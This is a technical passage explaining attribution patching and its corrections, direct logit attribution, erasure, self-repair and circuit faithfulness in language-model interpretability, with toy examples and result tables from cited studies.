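A zero baseline can also make the linear estimate less reliable. If a neuron's activation is 5 on the clean prompt and 4.5 on the counterfactual, an ordinary patch changes it by 0.5. Setting it to zero changes it by 5, and over that larger change the later layers' response can deviate much more from the slope measured at the clean activation.

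## How far gradient estimates depart from patching, and how they are corrected

For most feedforward neurons, attribution patching comes close to the measured effect. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* reports a test on Google's Gemma-2-9B that patched every feedforward neuron in three layers, one at a time, and compared the change in the logit difference with the gradient estimate. Summed over all these neurons, the errors were 1.4% to 1.8% of the effects, depending on the task. This total can hide large errors for a few neurons, and errors are often larger for attention heads and whole layers.

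### Important nodes with low scores

Kramár and colleagues searched Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters for important nodes that attribution patching scores near zero. They traced many of these misses to saturated attention or to effects that cancel each other.

Attention is saturated when a head gives nearly all its weight to one token. Suppose a head attends to two tokens, and softmax turns a score gap of 7 into a weight of 0.999 for the first. Patching that token's key vector changes the gap to −3, and the weight falls to 0.05. But the gradient of the weight with respect to the gap is only 0.0009 at the clean value. Multiplying it by the change of 10 gives an estimated fall of 0.009, about a hundredth of the true one.

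Kramár and colleagues correct this by recomputing the attention weights exactly for each patched query or key vector and using the gradient only for the steps after that. Doing so for every query and key takes less compute than two forward passes. In Pythia-12B, on a prompt asking which country Barcelona is in, this removed most of the serious false negatives among attention nodes. The correction applies only to query and key vectors. If a feedforward neuron influences where a later head attends, its estimate still depends on the gradient through softmax and can be far too low.

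Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, found a related bias. Attention weights must sum to one, so lowering the weight on one token raises the weight on others. The gradient of a head's output with respect to the attention score at position p is

α(p) × (value(p) − the head's weighted average of all values).

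If a head attends to two tokens with identical value vectors, the gradient with respect to each token's attention score is zero, even though the head's output depends on their shared value. A method called GIM changes the backward pass to give such scores more credit. *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora and colleagues) explains that GIM computes the softmax gradient as if the attention scores were half as large, which makes the weights less extreme. In the saturated example above, the slope rises from 0.0009 to 0.014. GIM also holds the normalisation scale constant and halves gradients at products, as relevance patching does.

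These changes don't necessarily bring the scores closer to single-node patching. With two identical value vectors, patching one attention score has no effect on the head's output, so the ordinary gradient is right about that patch. GIM's larger score makes more sense as a measure of what the two tokens contribute together. Holding the normalisation scale constant can also add error. In a toy model that only normalises a vector, Kramár and colleagues found that fixing the scale generally helped when the clean and counterfactual vectors were more than 60 degrees apart, but often hurt when they were closer. Patching one neuron barely changes the direction of the residual stream, so fixing the scale may add more error than it removes for neurons.

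### Effects that cancel

When a node's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel, a small error in estimating either one can also make the node look unimportant. Suppose a neuron has a direct effect of −10 and an indirect effect of +9, for a total of −1. If the gradient overestimates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is −10 + 9.9 = −0.1, a tenth of the true size.

To find such nodes, Kramár and colleagues developed GradDrop. It repeats the backward pass once for each layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and then averages the absolute values of the estimates. If the model in this example has ten layers and the indirect effect passes through only one of them, the estimates are:

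| Layer blocked | Size of the estimate |
|---|---|
| The layer that carries the indirect effect | 10 |
| Each of the eight other layers | 0.1 |
| The neuron's own layer | 0 |

These add up to 10.8. GradDrop divides by nine instead of ten, to make up for the run that blocks the neuron's own layer, and gets 1.2. This is close to the true size of 1, but it loses the sign. Kramár and colleagues call the combination of GradDrop and the attention repair AtP*.

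On the Barcelona prompt, GradDrop greatly improved the ranks of the feedforward neurons that attribution patching had missed most badly in Pythia-12B. To check whether cancellation had caused these misses, Kramár and colleagues divided the size of each neuron's direct effect by the size of its total effect. The median ratio was 0.77 among neurons with any direct effect, while three of the worst misses had ratios of 5.35, 12.2 and 0. In the first two, indirect effects must have cancelled most of the direct effect. The third had no direct effect to cancel, but two of its indirect effects may have cancelled each other, which GradDrop can also reveal.

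Such misses were a small minority, and they affected the compute needed to find 90% of the most important neurons much less than the compute needed to find all of them. Cancellation also tends to depend on the pair of prompts, so averaging over many pairs reduces the benefit of GradDrop. Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend plain attribution patching for neurons when a study covers many prompts, and AtP* when it covers only one pair. Attribution patching was only somewhat less effective on a pair of unrelated passages than on carefully matched prompts.

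These experiments tested how well the estimates ranked nodes, not how accurate their sizes were. The metric was the negative log probability of the correct token instead of a logit difference. Kramár and colleagues suggest that a logit difference might suit attribution patching better because it is linear in the final logits. For attention nodes in Pythia-12B, the choice of metric made little difference, but AtP* was notably worse at predicting the effects of denoising than of noising. The researchers had no satisfactory explanation for this gap.

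Researchers can also estimate what a search has missed. They set aside the nodes with the highest scores, patch random subsets of the rest, and calculate an upper confidence bound on the largest remaining effect.

### Correcting for curvature

Zhang and Wang estimate the error of attribution patching from the rate at which the slope itself changes, which is the curvature. If a patch changes one neuron's activation by δ, then

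effect = slope × δ + ½ × curvature × δ² + remainder.

Attribution patching keeps only the first-order term of the Taylor expansion. Suppose the logit difference is half the square of an activation, and a patch lowers the activation from 2 to 0. The true effect is −2. The slope at 2 is 2, so attribution patching estimates 2 × (−2) = −4. The second derivative is 1 everywhere, so the second-order term adds ½ × 1 × (−2)² = 2, which corrects the estimate exactly.

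An attention head's output has many coordinates, so the curvature is a matrix H, called the Hessian, and the second term becomes ½ δᵀHδ. H is usually too large to write out, but software can compute Hδ directly by differentiating the gradient once more. The correction takes one forward pass and two backward passes.

The second term uses only the curvature at the clean value. In the three-neuron toy model, the curvature at N1's clean value is zero, because N2's threshold lies further along the path. The correction therefore leaves N1's score at 6, twice the true effect. Zhang and Wang's error bound assumes that the output changes smoothly, which rules out sharp corners like the one at N2's threshold. Their multi-step version divides δ into K smaller changes and recomputes the slope and curvature at each one. For smooth functions, the bound on the remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/K².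 In the toy model, five steps reduce N1's score to 3.6.

The table gives the median error of attribution patching, relative to the measured effect, before and after a one-step correction. Zhang and Wang measured the log probability of the correct token, not a logit difference. They calculated the reduction in error for each prompt and then took the median, so the reported reduction doesn't always match the ratio of the two error columns.

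| Component | Model | Error before | Error after | Median reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads | GPT-2 small | 5.1% | 1.3% | 74.5% |
| Attention heads | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 5.4% | 0.5% | 90.4% |
| Neurons, before the activation function | GPT-2 small | 32.8% | 12.1% | 63.1% |
| Neurons, before the activation function | Pythia-410M | 35.2% | 11.7% | 66.7% |
| Neurons, before the activation function | Pythia-2.8B | 35.4% | 15.6% | 55.8% |
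| Neurons, after the activation function | Pythia-410M | 4.3% | 4.0% | 7.0% |
| Neurons, after the activation function | Pythia-2.8B | 6.2% | 6.1% | 2.2% |

### Why the measuring point matters

In these models, a neuron's activation is a = f(z), where f is the activation function and z is the weighted sum of the neuron's inputs. Patching z has the same effect on the output as patching a, because setting z to its counterfactual value also sets a to its counterfactual value. The gradient estimates differ, however, because an estimate based on z approximates f as a straight line, while an estimate based on a uses the true change in f.

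GPT-2 and Pythia use the GELU activation function, a smoothed version of ReLU. If a patch changes a neuron's input z from 2 to −2, its activation a falls by 2.0. The slope of GELU at z = 2 is about 1.09, so a gradient estimate based on z multiplies 1.09 by 4 and overstates the fall as 4.3. An estimate based on a uses the actual fall of 2.0, so error can come only from the rest of the network.

For this reason, Kramár and colleagues use activations measured after the activation function, and the scores in the previous section also use these activations. Little error then remains to correct, and Zhang and Wang recommend plain attribution patching in this case. The reductions of 56% to 67% apply only when researchers measure neurons before the activation function, and they could avoid most of the error by measuring after it.

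Zhang and Wang argue instead that the error comes mainly from the response of later layers, and that the curvature of a neuron's own activation function, f, is a poor guide to it. Across three model families, the curvature of the output with respect to z was 2 to 66 times the curvature of f, and the two had a correlation of only 0.04. Correcting estimates with the curvature of f alone produced errors above 750%.

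Their comparison leaves out a factor, though. If M is the output measure, the chain rule gives

curvature of M in z = (slope of M in a) × (curvature of f) + (curvature of M in a) × (slope of f)².

The curvature of f affects the output only after being multiplied by the slope of M with respect to a, which varies between neurons and can be negative. Without that factor, the two curvatures have different units, so their ratio is hard to interpret. They could also be weakly correlated even if f caused all the error.

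The error rates suggest that the activation function f causes most of the error for neurons. In Pythia-410M, moving only the measuring point, from before f to after it, cuts the median error from 35.2% to 4.3%. Another of their tests supports this. For 128 neurons in the last layer of the same model, measured before f, attribution patching had an error of 33.3% when the output measure was a single logit. Only the final normalisation comes between those neurons and the logits, so later layers cannot be responsible. For attention heads, Zhang and Wang's explanation is more convincing, because a head's output has no activation function of its own.

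The last-layer test is also their only direct comparison of output measures for neurons. The correction reduced the error from 38.9% to 11.8% for the logit difference and from 40.9% to 15.4% for log probability. Attribution patching therefore looks slightly worse with log probability.

### Flagging unreliable estimates

Zhang and Wang also use curvature to predict which estimates are unreliable. Their reliability score divides the size of the correction by the size of the original estimate:

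score = |½ δᵀHδ| / |slope × δ|.

Despite the score's name, a high value means that the estimate is less reliable. A test on 3,600 attention heads and neurons in Pythia-410M counted an estimate as bad if it was wrong by more than 50%. With a threshold of 0.3, the score flagged 40% of the components. It caught 89% of the bad estimates, but only 36% of the flagged components had bad estimates. Out of 1,000 components, that means about 400 flags, of which 144 are correct, and 18 missed bad estimates.

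One estimate flagged as unreliable was for an attention head in GPT-2 small that detects repeated tokens. On the task with John and Mary, this head had the seventh-largest measured effect, 0.765, but attribution patching estimated 0.174 and ranked it 27th. The estimate's reliability score was 1.32. The one-step correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th.

Computing the score used to flag a component already requires the product Hδ, so the one-step correction takes almost no further computation. Flagging saves computation mainly when the next step is more computationally intensive, such as a multi-step correction or an exact patch.

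For single neurons, an exact patch is usually the better choice, since it takes one forward pass and has no error. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* found that one Hessian-vector product on Qwen3-8B took about as long as 15 exact patches. Zhang and Wang describe a method that needs less compute because it covers all components with one product, but each component's share of that product includes its interactions with all the others, which don't affect a patch of that component alone. For 1,152 attention heads in Qwen3-8B, the combined size of a head's interactions was typically 77 times its own curvature.

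### Errors for the most important heads

The median errors in the table above include many components with little effect. Zhang and Wang also looked at the five attention heads with the largest measured effects on each prompt. They divided the average error for these heads by the range of measured effects.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
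| GPT-2 small, John and Mary | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, John and Mary | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia-410M, John and Mary | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.7% | 65.6% | 64.4% |

The one-step correction doubled the error for Pythia-410M on the task with John and Mary, because the patches there were too large to approximate with a single curvature term. On factual prompts, even five steps made little difference.

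Curvature alone probably doesn't explain these remaining errors. For Pythia-410M on the task with John and Mary, integrated gradients had an error of 17.3% with ten steps and 18.5% with 35, even though the method is exact for a single head given enough steps. The estimates and the measurements may have covered slightly different interventions, or numerical errors may have built up.

GIM's performance in these comparisons depends heavily on the choice of components. On one set of 20 prompts for Pythia-410M, it reduced the typical error for attention heads from 4.4% to 2.6%. But for the five most important heads, it was less accurate than attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks. In GPT-2 small, the error for these heads rose from 18.1% to 54.7%. Zhang and Wang point out that GIM was designed for a different purpose, finding sets of connections that together preserve a model's behaviour.

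The errors also depend on what replaces the activation. Setting a head's activation to zero, instead of using its value from another prompt, raised the median error of attribution patching from 4.9% to 13.2% in GPT-2 small but lowered it from 13.3% to 9.4% in Pythia-410M.

Errors of this size can change the order of the heads. Zhang and Wang ranked all heads by attribution patching and by measured effect, then compared the two rankings using a correlation called Kendall's tau. Tau was 0.35 for Pythia-410M on the task with John and Mary, which means about two thirds of all pairs of heads were in the right order. The highest value was 0.72, for Gemma-2-2B on facts, where about 86% of pairs were in the right order. The one-step correction changed tau by at most 0.015. Many of the misordered pairs probably involve heads with little effect, whose exact order rarely matters.

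### Learning from a few exact patches

Guided-AP, the method in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, doesn't need to know what causes the errors. It patches a small sample of neurons and uses their errors to adjust the estimates for the rest. The steps for one prompt and one layer are:

1. Estimate every neuron's effect with attribution patching.
2. Divide the neurons into eight equal groups by the size of their estimates, and patch eight neurons from each group.
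3. Find the median error of these 64 estimates and add it to the estimate of every neuron that hasn't been patched.
4. Patch the 192 remaining neurons with the largest estimates, and use the measured effects for them.

This helps when most errors in a layer have the same sign. For example, if most estimates are about 0.002 too low, adding 0.002 to every estimate makes most of them more accurate. In roughly half of the cases in Gemma-2-9B, at least three quarters of the errors had the same sign.

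The researchers tested Guided-AP on the logit-difference effects of every feedforward neuron in three layers of Gemma-2-9B, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, which have 14,336, 17,408 and 25,600 such neurons per layer, respectively. The tasks were choosing the right name, recalling facts and subject-verb agreement. The baseline used the same computing time to patch the neurons with the largest estimates, and left the other estimates unchanged. Guided-AP's average error was 17% to 26% lower than the baseline's in Gemma-2-9B, 11% to 24% lower in Qwen3-14B, and 14% to 18% lower in Qwen3-32B. The Qwen3-32B results are less certain because they cover only 10 prompts for the name task, 31 for facts and 40 for agreement.

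The table compares several methods on 30 prompts per task in Gemma-2-9B. The error is the sum of all neurons' absolute errors divided by the sum of their absolute measured effects. The curvature correction and integrated gradients were applied only to the 256 neurons with the largest estimates.

| Method | Error, names | Error, facts | Error, agreement | Seconds per layer, names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
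| Attribution patching | 1.47% | 1.83% | 1.40% | 0.29 |
| Patching the top-ranked neurons | 1.29% | 1.73% | 0.91% | 2.61 |
| One-step curvature correction | 1.32% | 1.76% | 1.03% | 18.69 |
| Integrated gradients, eight points | 1.31% | 1.76% | 0.92% | 147.10 |
| Guided-AP | 0.95% | 1.23% | 0.72% | 2.69 |
| Patching every neuron | 0% | 0% | 0% | 125.24 |

The curvature correction took seven times as long as patching the top-ranked neurons and was less accurate. Computing integrated gradients for 256 neurons took longer than patching all 14,336.

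Guided-AP's advantage is small in absolute terms, because attribution patching already had a total error below 2%. Both methods found nearly all of the ten most important neurons, so the extra accuracy matters little for finding the top-ranked neurons. It matters more when adding up the effects of thousands of neurons, because small errors with the same sign accumulate.

Rounding may also account for some of the shared error. Every effect is calculated relative to the same clean logit difference, so a rounding error in that number shifts all the effects equally. Recalculating the measured effects with more precise final logits reduced Guided-AP's advantage in Gemma-2-9B to between 10% and 23%.

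### When learned corrections do harm

The sample has to represent the neurons it will correct. Learning the shift from the 256 neurons with the largest estimates, instead of from a separate sample, raised the error in eight of nine combinations of model and task. In Gemma-2-9B, the error for names and agreement almost doubled compared with patching the same number of neurons and applying no shift. Neurons with large estimates evidently have different errors from the rest.

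A version of Guided-AP for attention heads learns each head's typical error from 50 prompts and applies it to new ones. It lowered the error in the heads' average effects by 75% to 79% on factual prompts in two Qwen models, but raised it by 52% on the name task in Qwen2.5-7B. The training measurements came disproportionately from prompts on which a head had a large estimate, so the learned errors may not have been typical of that head.

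Learning which heads to patch can also increase the error. With 16 patches per prompt, choosing heads by their predicted error gave a 29% higher final error on the name task in Qwen2.5-7B than using the same total computing time to patch the heads with the largest estimates. On factual prompts, the error was 18% higher in that model and 20% higher in Qwen3-8B.

### An estimate with the wrong sign

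Attribution patching can also fail badly in one model and work well in another on the same task. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, compared it with activation patching in two models that control robots. They altered the robots' instructions, for example by replacing "left" with "right". They patched the attention output of whole layers and measured the error in the predicted movement, so the results don't carry over directly to neurons or logits.

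The correlation between attribution patching estimates and measured effects was 0.946 in GR00T N1.7 but 0.089 in π0.5, no better than chance. The worst errors in π0.5 came from instructions with reversed directions. In four layers, the estimates were close to zero or slightly positive, while the measured effects were strongly negative. Leaving out these instructions raised the correlation only to 0.097, although the rank correlation improved from 0.097 to 0.251.

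A linear estimate can err more for a whole layer than for one neuron, because patching the layer changes far more. But component size can't by itself explain the difference, because Wulff and Cangelosi also patched whole layers in GR00T N1.7, where the estimates were accurate. Good agreement in one model is therefore weak evidence of good agreement in another. A researcher who moves to a new model can check agreement by patching a few dozen nodes there, including some with low estimates.

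## Why direct contributions and patching effects disagree

A neuron's direct contribution can differ from its patching effect even when both are exact, whereas gradient estimates differ from patching effects because they are approximations. In the three-neuron toy model, N1 directly adds 2 to the logit difference, but patching it lowers the logit difference by 3. The direct contribution leaves out N1's influence on N2 and N3, which the patching effect includes.

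Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, account for such gaps with an exact sum. They apply it to groups of attention heads, but the arithmetic is the same for one neuron:

fall in the logit difference = fall in the node's own contribution + falls in later nodes' contributions + effect of the change in normalisation scale.

The first two terms use the clean run's scale, and everything else comes from one patched run. When N1 is patched, N2's contribution falls by 3 and N3's rises by 2, so the sum for N1 is 2 + (3 − 2) + 0 = 3.

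Which measure to use depends on the question.

| Question | Measure |
|---|---|
| How much did this node itself add to the logit difference on this prompt? | Direct contribution |
| How much of the gap between two prompts does the node itself add? | Direct contribution on the clean prompt minus the one on the counterfactual |
| How would the logit difference change if the node had its counterfactual value? | Activation patching |
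| Which later nodes pass on or offset the change? | Their direct contributions before and after the patch |
| Does the node matter when another node is missing? | Patching it with the other node already replaced |

### Influence through later layers

McGrath and colleagues compared each layer's direct contribution with the effect of replacing its output, using a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model and 1,209 factual prompts. Replacing an early layer's output greatly changed the top token's logit, although early layers added almost nothing to that logit directly. The two measures correlated well only in late layers, where few layers remain to pass on a change. For most prompts and layers, however, the direct contribution was larger than the effect of replacement, so later layers must have offset part of the change through erasure or self-repair.

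A researcher can find out how much later layers contribute by measuring the direct effect with path patching and subtracting it from the total effect, as *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) does.

A head can have a large patching effect without being the kind of head a researcher is looking for. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) looks for attention heads that settle the answer when the worked examples in a prompt conflict. Patching an earlier head that encodes the conflict removes the conflict and changes the answer, even though that head did nothing to settle it. The paper calls such heads false positives and uses direct logit attribution instead of patching. These heads do influence the answer, so they are false positives only in a search for heads that settle the conflict. However, direct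 logit attribution would miss a head that settles the conflict by changing what later layers do.

### Different baselines

A direct contribution compares a neuron with one that adds nothing, while activation patching compares the neuron's clean activation with its counterfactual one. Suppose N1's counterfactual value were 1 instead of 0. Three correct measurements of N1 would then give different numbers. Its direct contribution on the clean prompt would still be 2, and the difference between its direct contributions on the two prompts would be 1. Patching would still lower the logit difference by 3, because at N1 = 1 the neuron N2 is off and N3 cancels N1's own contribution.

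Patching studies can also disagree with each other when they use different replacement values. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put every replacement on a common scale:

fraction = (clean value − replacement) / (clean value − counterfactual value).

An ordinary counterfactual patch has a fraction of 1. If N1's activation is 2 on the clean prompt and 1 on the counterfactual, setting N1 to zero has a fraction of 2, because it moves the activation twice as far as the patch does. If the activations are 5 and 4.5, setting the neuron to zero has a fraction of 10. Replacing a neuron's activation with its average over a balanced set of prompts gives a fraction of about one half on average, but the fraction for a particular pair can be far from that if the two activations are nearly equal.

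Using the same replacement value for direct contributions and patching effects removes one source of disagreement between them. Any remaining gap comes from later layers or the normalisation scale.

### Erasure

Later layers can remove what an earlier node added to the residual stream, which is called erasure. Direct logit attribution still gives the earlier node its full score and gives the later ones scores of the opposite sign. In the toy model, N1 adds 2 to the logit difference and N3 subtracts 2. Without N2, N1 would still have a direct contribution of 2, but patching it would not change the logit difference.

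Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a clear case in GELU-4L, a language model with four layers. To track how much of a head's output b remains in the residual stream a, they computed

projection ratio = (a · b) / (b · b).

The ratio is 1 when the output is fully present and 0 when none of it remains. On 300 samples of training text, the ratio for one head in the first layer stayed near 1 until the end of the second layer, then fell to 0.12 after the third layer's attention block. Six of that block's eight heads added vectors that pointed the opposite way, and together they removed a median of 90.7% of the first-layer head's output. When the researchers subtracted that output from the input those six heads used to compute their value vectors, the ratio stayed at 0.91, so most of the removal was a response to the first-layer head's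 output.

The first head's output and its removal by the six later heads were also scored on the logit difference between the model's top two next tokens. The two scores had a correlation of −0.70, and the fitted line had a slope of −0.61, so the later heads cancelled about 61% of the first head's apparent contribution.

Finally, they wrote four prompts and chose answer tokens whose unembedding vectors aligned with the first head's output, so that the head had a high direct score on each. One prompt ended with "either on the top or on the", which the model completed with "bottom". Replacing the head's input with unrelated text barely changed its score. The same replacement strongly affected the scores of four other high-scoring heads.

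This last test shows that the head's score didn't depend on the prompt, but a head that always added the same vector would give the same result without erasing anything. The projection ratios and the correlation are better evidence of erasure. In either case, subtracting the head's score on an unrelated prompt would have exposed the misleading scores by bringing them close to zero.

All this evidence concerns one head in one small model. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports a related pattern between whole layers of much larger models. Over about 100,000 tokens, each layer in five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, tended to add a vector to the stream that partly opposed the previous layer's, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. GPT-2 and Phi didn't show this pattern. Scaling one layer's contribution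 up or down made the next layer's opposition grow or shrink roughly in proportion, so the opposition is at least partly a response to that contribution.

The pattern was strongest in the first two thirds of each network, so direct scores for neurons there may be the least reliable guide to how much of their contribution remains at the output. But Patrawala and colleagues did not measure effects on logits, and a layer can oppose the previous layer overall without cancelling a particular neuron's contribution to a particular logit difference. To check a single neuron, a researcher can patch it and see whether the negative contributions of later nodes become less negative.

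### Self-repair

Self-repair happens when later components change their contributions in a way that offsets the loss of an earlier one. To see how this can hide a neuron's importance, add a fourth neuron to the toy model, N4 = ReLU(2 − N1), with a multiplier of 1.5. (N4 would also raise the counterfactual prompt's logit difference to 3, so this example treats the patch simply as setting N1 to zero on the clean prompt.)

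| Contribution to the logit difference | Intact run | N1 set to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| N1 | +2 | 0 |
| N2 | +3 | 0 |
| N3 | −2 | 0 |
| N4 | 0 | +3 |
| Logit difference | 3 | 3 |

N1 still has a direct contribution of 2, but its patching effect is now zero. Both values are correct, because N1 does contribute 2 in the intact run, and the model still gives the same answer without it. To learn why the answer stays the same, we have to compare the later neurons' contributions in the two runs. N3 offsets part of the loss because it no longer has anything to erase. N4 is a backup that is inactive in the intact run and contributes only when N1 is removed.

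McGrath and colleagues observed both kinds of response in Chinchilla 7B. They replaced each layer's output at the last position with its outputs on 15 other prompts. When they replaced an attention layer's output, a later attention layer often contributed more to the top token's logit, and late feedforward layers that had been lowering that logit lowered it less. They named the first response the Hydra effect. The responses were strongest in the middle layers, where together they restored about 70% of the lost logit. Chinchilla was trained without dropout, a method that randomly switches off parts of a network during training. The earlier explanation that models learn to repair themselves because of dropout therefore can't account for the responses in Chinchilla.

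Whole layers are a drastic thing to remove, and these prompts were all about facts. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, therefore replaced single attention heads on ordinary text, using a million tokens for most of their models. They defined

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect.

If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the right token's logit and removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the difference of 0.3 is called self-repair. "Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models" reports partial repair of many late heads in several model families, including Llama. The amount varied widely from one token to the next. Sometimes it exceeded the head's direct effect, so removing a helpful head raised the right token's logit.

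Some of the repair came from a small number of feedforward neurons. For one head in Llama-7B, on the tokens where the head's direct effect was largest, a single neuron in the last layer offset 10% of that effect in over 40% of cases. Many of these neurons behaved like N3, opposing the answer in the intact run and opposing it less after the head was removed. Different neurons did the repair on different prompts. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest repairers of a chosen head on more than 16% of the tokens studied. These results all come from removing heads, so they don't show that models repair damage to single neurons.

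Ahmad and colleagues came closer to testing that. They asked four models from 2024, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, whether short factual statements were true or false. In each model, giving one or two feedforward neurons the values they had on the opposite statement removed 53% to 57% of the margin between the right and wrong verdicts. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, a single neuron in layer 18 had this effect. They then changed these core neurons' activations in steps and measured the contributions of 81 later directions, including feedforward neurons, attention neurons and combinations of them. Of these, 68 responded roughly in proportion to the change. As the core neurons' signal weakened, 52 of the 68 shifted towards the right verdict and the other 16 shifted away from it.

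Ahmad and colleagues conclude that self-repair occurs when opposition already present in the intact model weakens, as with N3, and not when a component switches on. A proportional response doesn't establish this, because N4's contribution also rises in a straight line as N1 falls from 2 to 0, even though N4 is inactive in the intact run. Distinguishing the two explanations requires measuring each direction's contribution in the intact model, where some of the directions they studied contributed almost nothing. Their experiment also can't show how often models fully compensate for the loss of a neuron, because they chose the core neurons for their large measured effects, which a fully compensated neuron wouldn't have.

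A backup such as N4 is hard to find because patching it in the intact model has no effect. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, prove that a component's activation, gradient and individual ablation effect can all fail to distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant component. Their method measures each candidate's ablation effect twice, once in the intact model and once with the main components removed. Removing N4 alone changes nothing, but removing it when N1 is set to zero lowers the logit difference from 3 to 0. Removing an irrelevant neuron would have no effect in either case.

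The test used GPT-2 small and a task in which the model chooses between two names, such as John and Mary. Removing the three main heads that copy the right name lowered the margin between the names by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight known backup heads compensated. The new method ranked a backup head above a non-backup head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. Comparing each head's direct contribution before and after the removal scored slightly higher, at 97%, but the test favoured that method because researchers had originally identified the backup heads in a similar way.

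Gong and colleagues also tested models from six other architecture families, again looking only at attention heads. Llama-7B has 4,833,280 nodes on a ten-token prompt, counting feedforward and attention neurons, so testing each one with their method would take about 9.7 million forward passes, twice as many as ordinary patching. Comparing direct contributions takes only two passes once the researcher has chosen which neuron to remove, so it is the more practical first check, although it can miss a backup that works through later layers.

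Self-repair may be weaker in larger models. On a similar name task, Gupta and colleagues removed enough of the heads that retrieve the right name from each of six Pythia models to take away 0.5 logits of direct contribution. In the 410-million-parameter model, the rest of the network offset the whole loss. In the 12-billion-parameter model, a loss of 0.38 logits remained. Part of the reason is that the smaller model had stronger heads that suppress the right name, and these suppressed it less once the retrieval heads were removed. The trend also appeared in a second model family, OPT. If it holds for neurons, results from small models would overstate how often a high direct contribution comes with a low patching effect.

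### Changes in the normalisation scale

The entropy neurons that Stolfo and colleagues studied affect the output mainly through the normalisation scale. Such a neuron does not directly push the output towards either token, as its direct contribution correctly shows, but it still changes the size of the logit difference between them, which patching correctly detects.

The effect can be large. Stolfo and colleagues tested GPT-2 Small on 100-token passages followed by an exact repeat, which makes each token in the repeat easy to predict. During the repeat, they kept one entropy neuron's activation from rising above its average in the first copy. This cut the entropy of the model's predictions, a measure of its uncertainty, by up to 70%. On ordinary text, the same neuron slightly increased the loss when the model was right and limited the loss when the model was confidently wrong.

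Repeating a patch with the final normalisation scale held fixed shows how much of the effect comes from changes in that scale. This works best for neurons in the last layer, because each block also normalises its input. An early neuron that lengthens the residual stream can therefore change later activations too, and fixing the final scale doesn't remove that influence.

Ordinary components can also change the scale. Rushing and Nanda found that removing an attention head often shortens the residual stream, so the normalisation enlarges what remains and offsets part of the loss. For one late head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it mattered most, this happened 91% of the time when they replaced its output with its output on other text, and 100% of the time when they replaced it with zero. Their rough estimate is that rescaling offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect on average. To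 limit the problem, they suggest holding the scale fixed or avoiding zero as a replacement.

The offset is probably smaller for a single neuron than for a head, because a neuron changes the scale less. It is probably also smaller for a logit difference than for the single logit that Rushing and Nanda measured, because a logit difference is usually smaller. In Ahmad and colleagues' experiments, rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the responses of the later directions they checked.

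Stolfo and colleagues also describe token frequency neurons, which regulate confidence without relying on the scale. They raise or lower each token's logit according to how common the token is. Direct logit attribution can detect these neurons when one of the two candidate tokens is much more common than the other. If the two are equally common, a neuron's direct contributions to their logits cancel, so its direct score for the logit difference is close to zero even if it changes the model's other predictions considerably.

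## Whether the top-ranked neurons together carry the behaviour

Patching effects and direct contributions describe one neuron at a time, but most behaviours depend on many neurons. To test a ranking, researchers keep the top neurons as a set, called a circuit, and disable everything else. If the set carries the behaviour, the model should still prefer the right answer by about the same margin as before.

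### Faithfulness and completeness

Arora and colleagues use two tests. Faithfulness keeps the set and ablates the other candidate nodes, while completeness ablates the set and keeps the others. To ablate a node is to fix it at a replacement value, such as its average over many prompts. Nodes that are not ablated recompute their activations from whatever now reaches them. If m is the average logit difference, then

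faithfulness = (m(only the set works) − m(nothing works)) / (m(intact model) − m(nothing works)),

completeness = (m(all but the set works) − m(nothing works)) / (m(intact model) − m(nothing works)).

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. The name "completeness" is confusing because a lower score means a more complete circuit.

The three-neuron toy model illustrates how sets of neurons can behave. Its logit difference is N1 + 3 × N2 − N3, and ablating a neuron sets it to its counterfactual value of zero.

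| Neurons kept | N1 | N2 | N3 | Logit difference | Faithfulness | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.67 | 0 |
| N2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| N1 and N2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 1.67 | 0 |
| N1 and N3 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| N2 and N3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 |
| All three | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

Patching either N1 or N2 lowers the logit difference by 3, so an exact ranking ties them for first. But N2 on its own has a faithfulness of 0, because it needs N1 as input. Keeping both gives a faithfulness of 1.67, because the set leaves out N3, which suppresses the right answer. A researcher who selects only neurons with helpful effects will tend to get a score above 1, while one who selects by absolute size would eventually add N3 and bring the score back to 1. Completeness alone is a weak test here, because N2 has perfect completeness even though it can't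 produce any of the behaviour without N1.

Redundancy causes a different failure. In the earlier example, A and B are redundant neurons, and the later neuron that combines them is left running throughout. An exact ranking scores both A and B at zero, so a set chosen by score would contain neither. If the set did include A, its faithfulness would be 1, but its completeness would also be 1, because B is enough without A.

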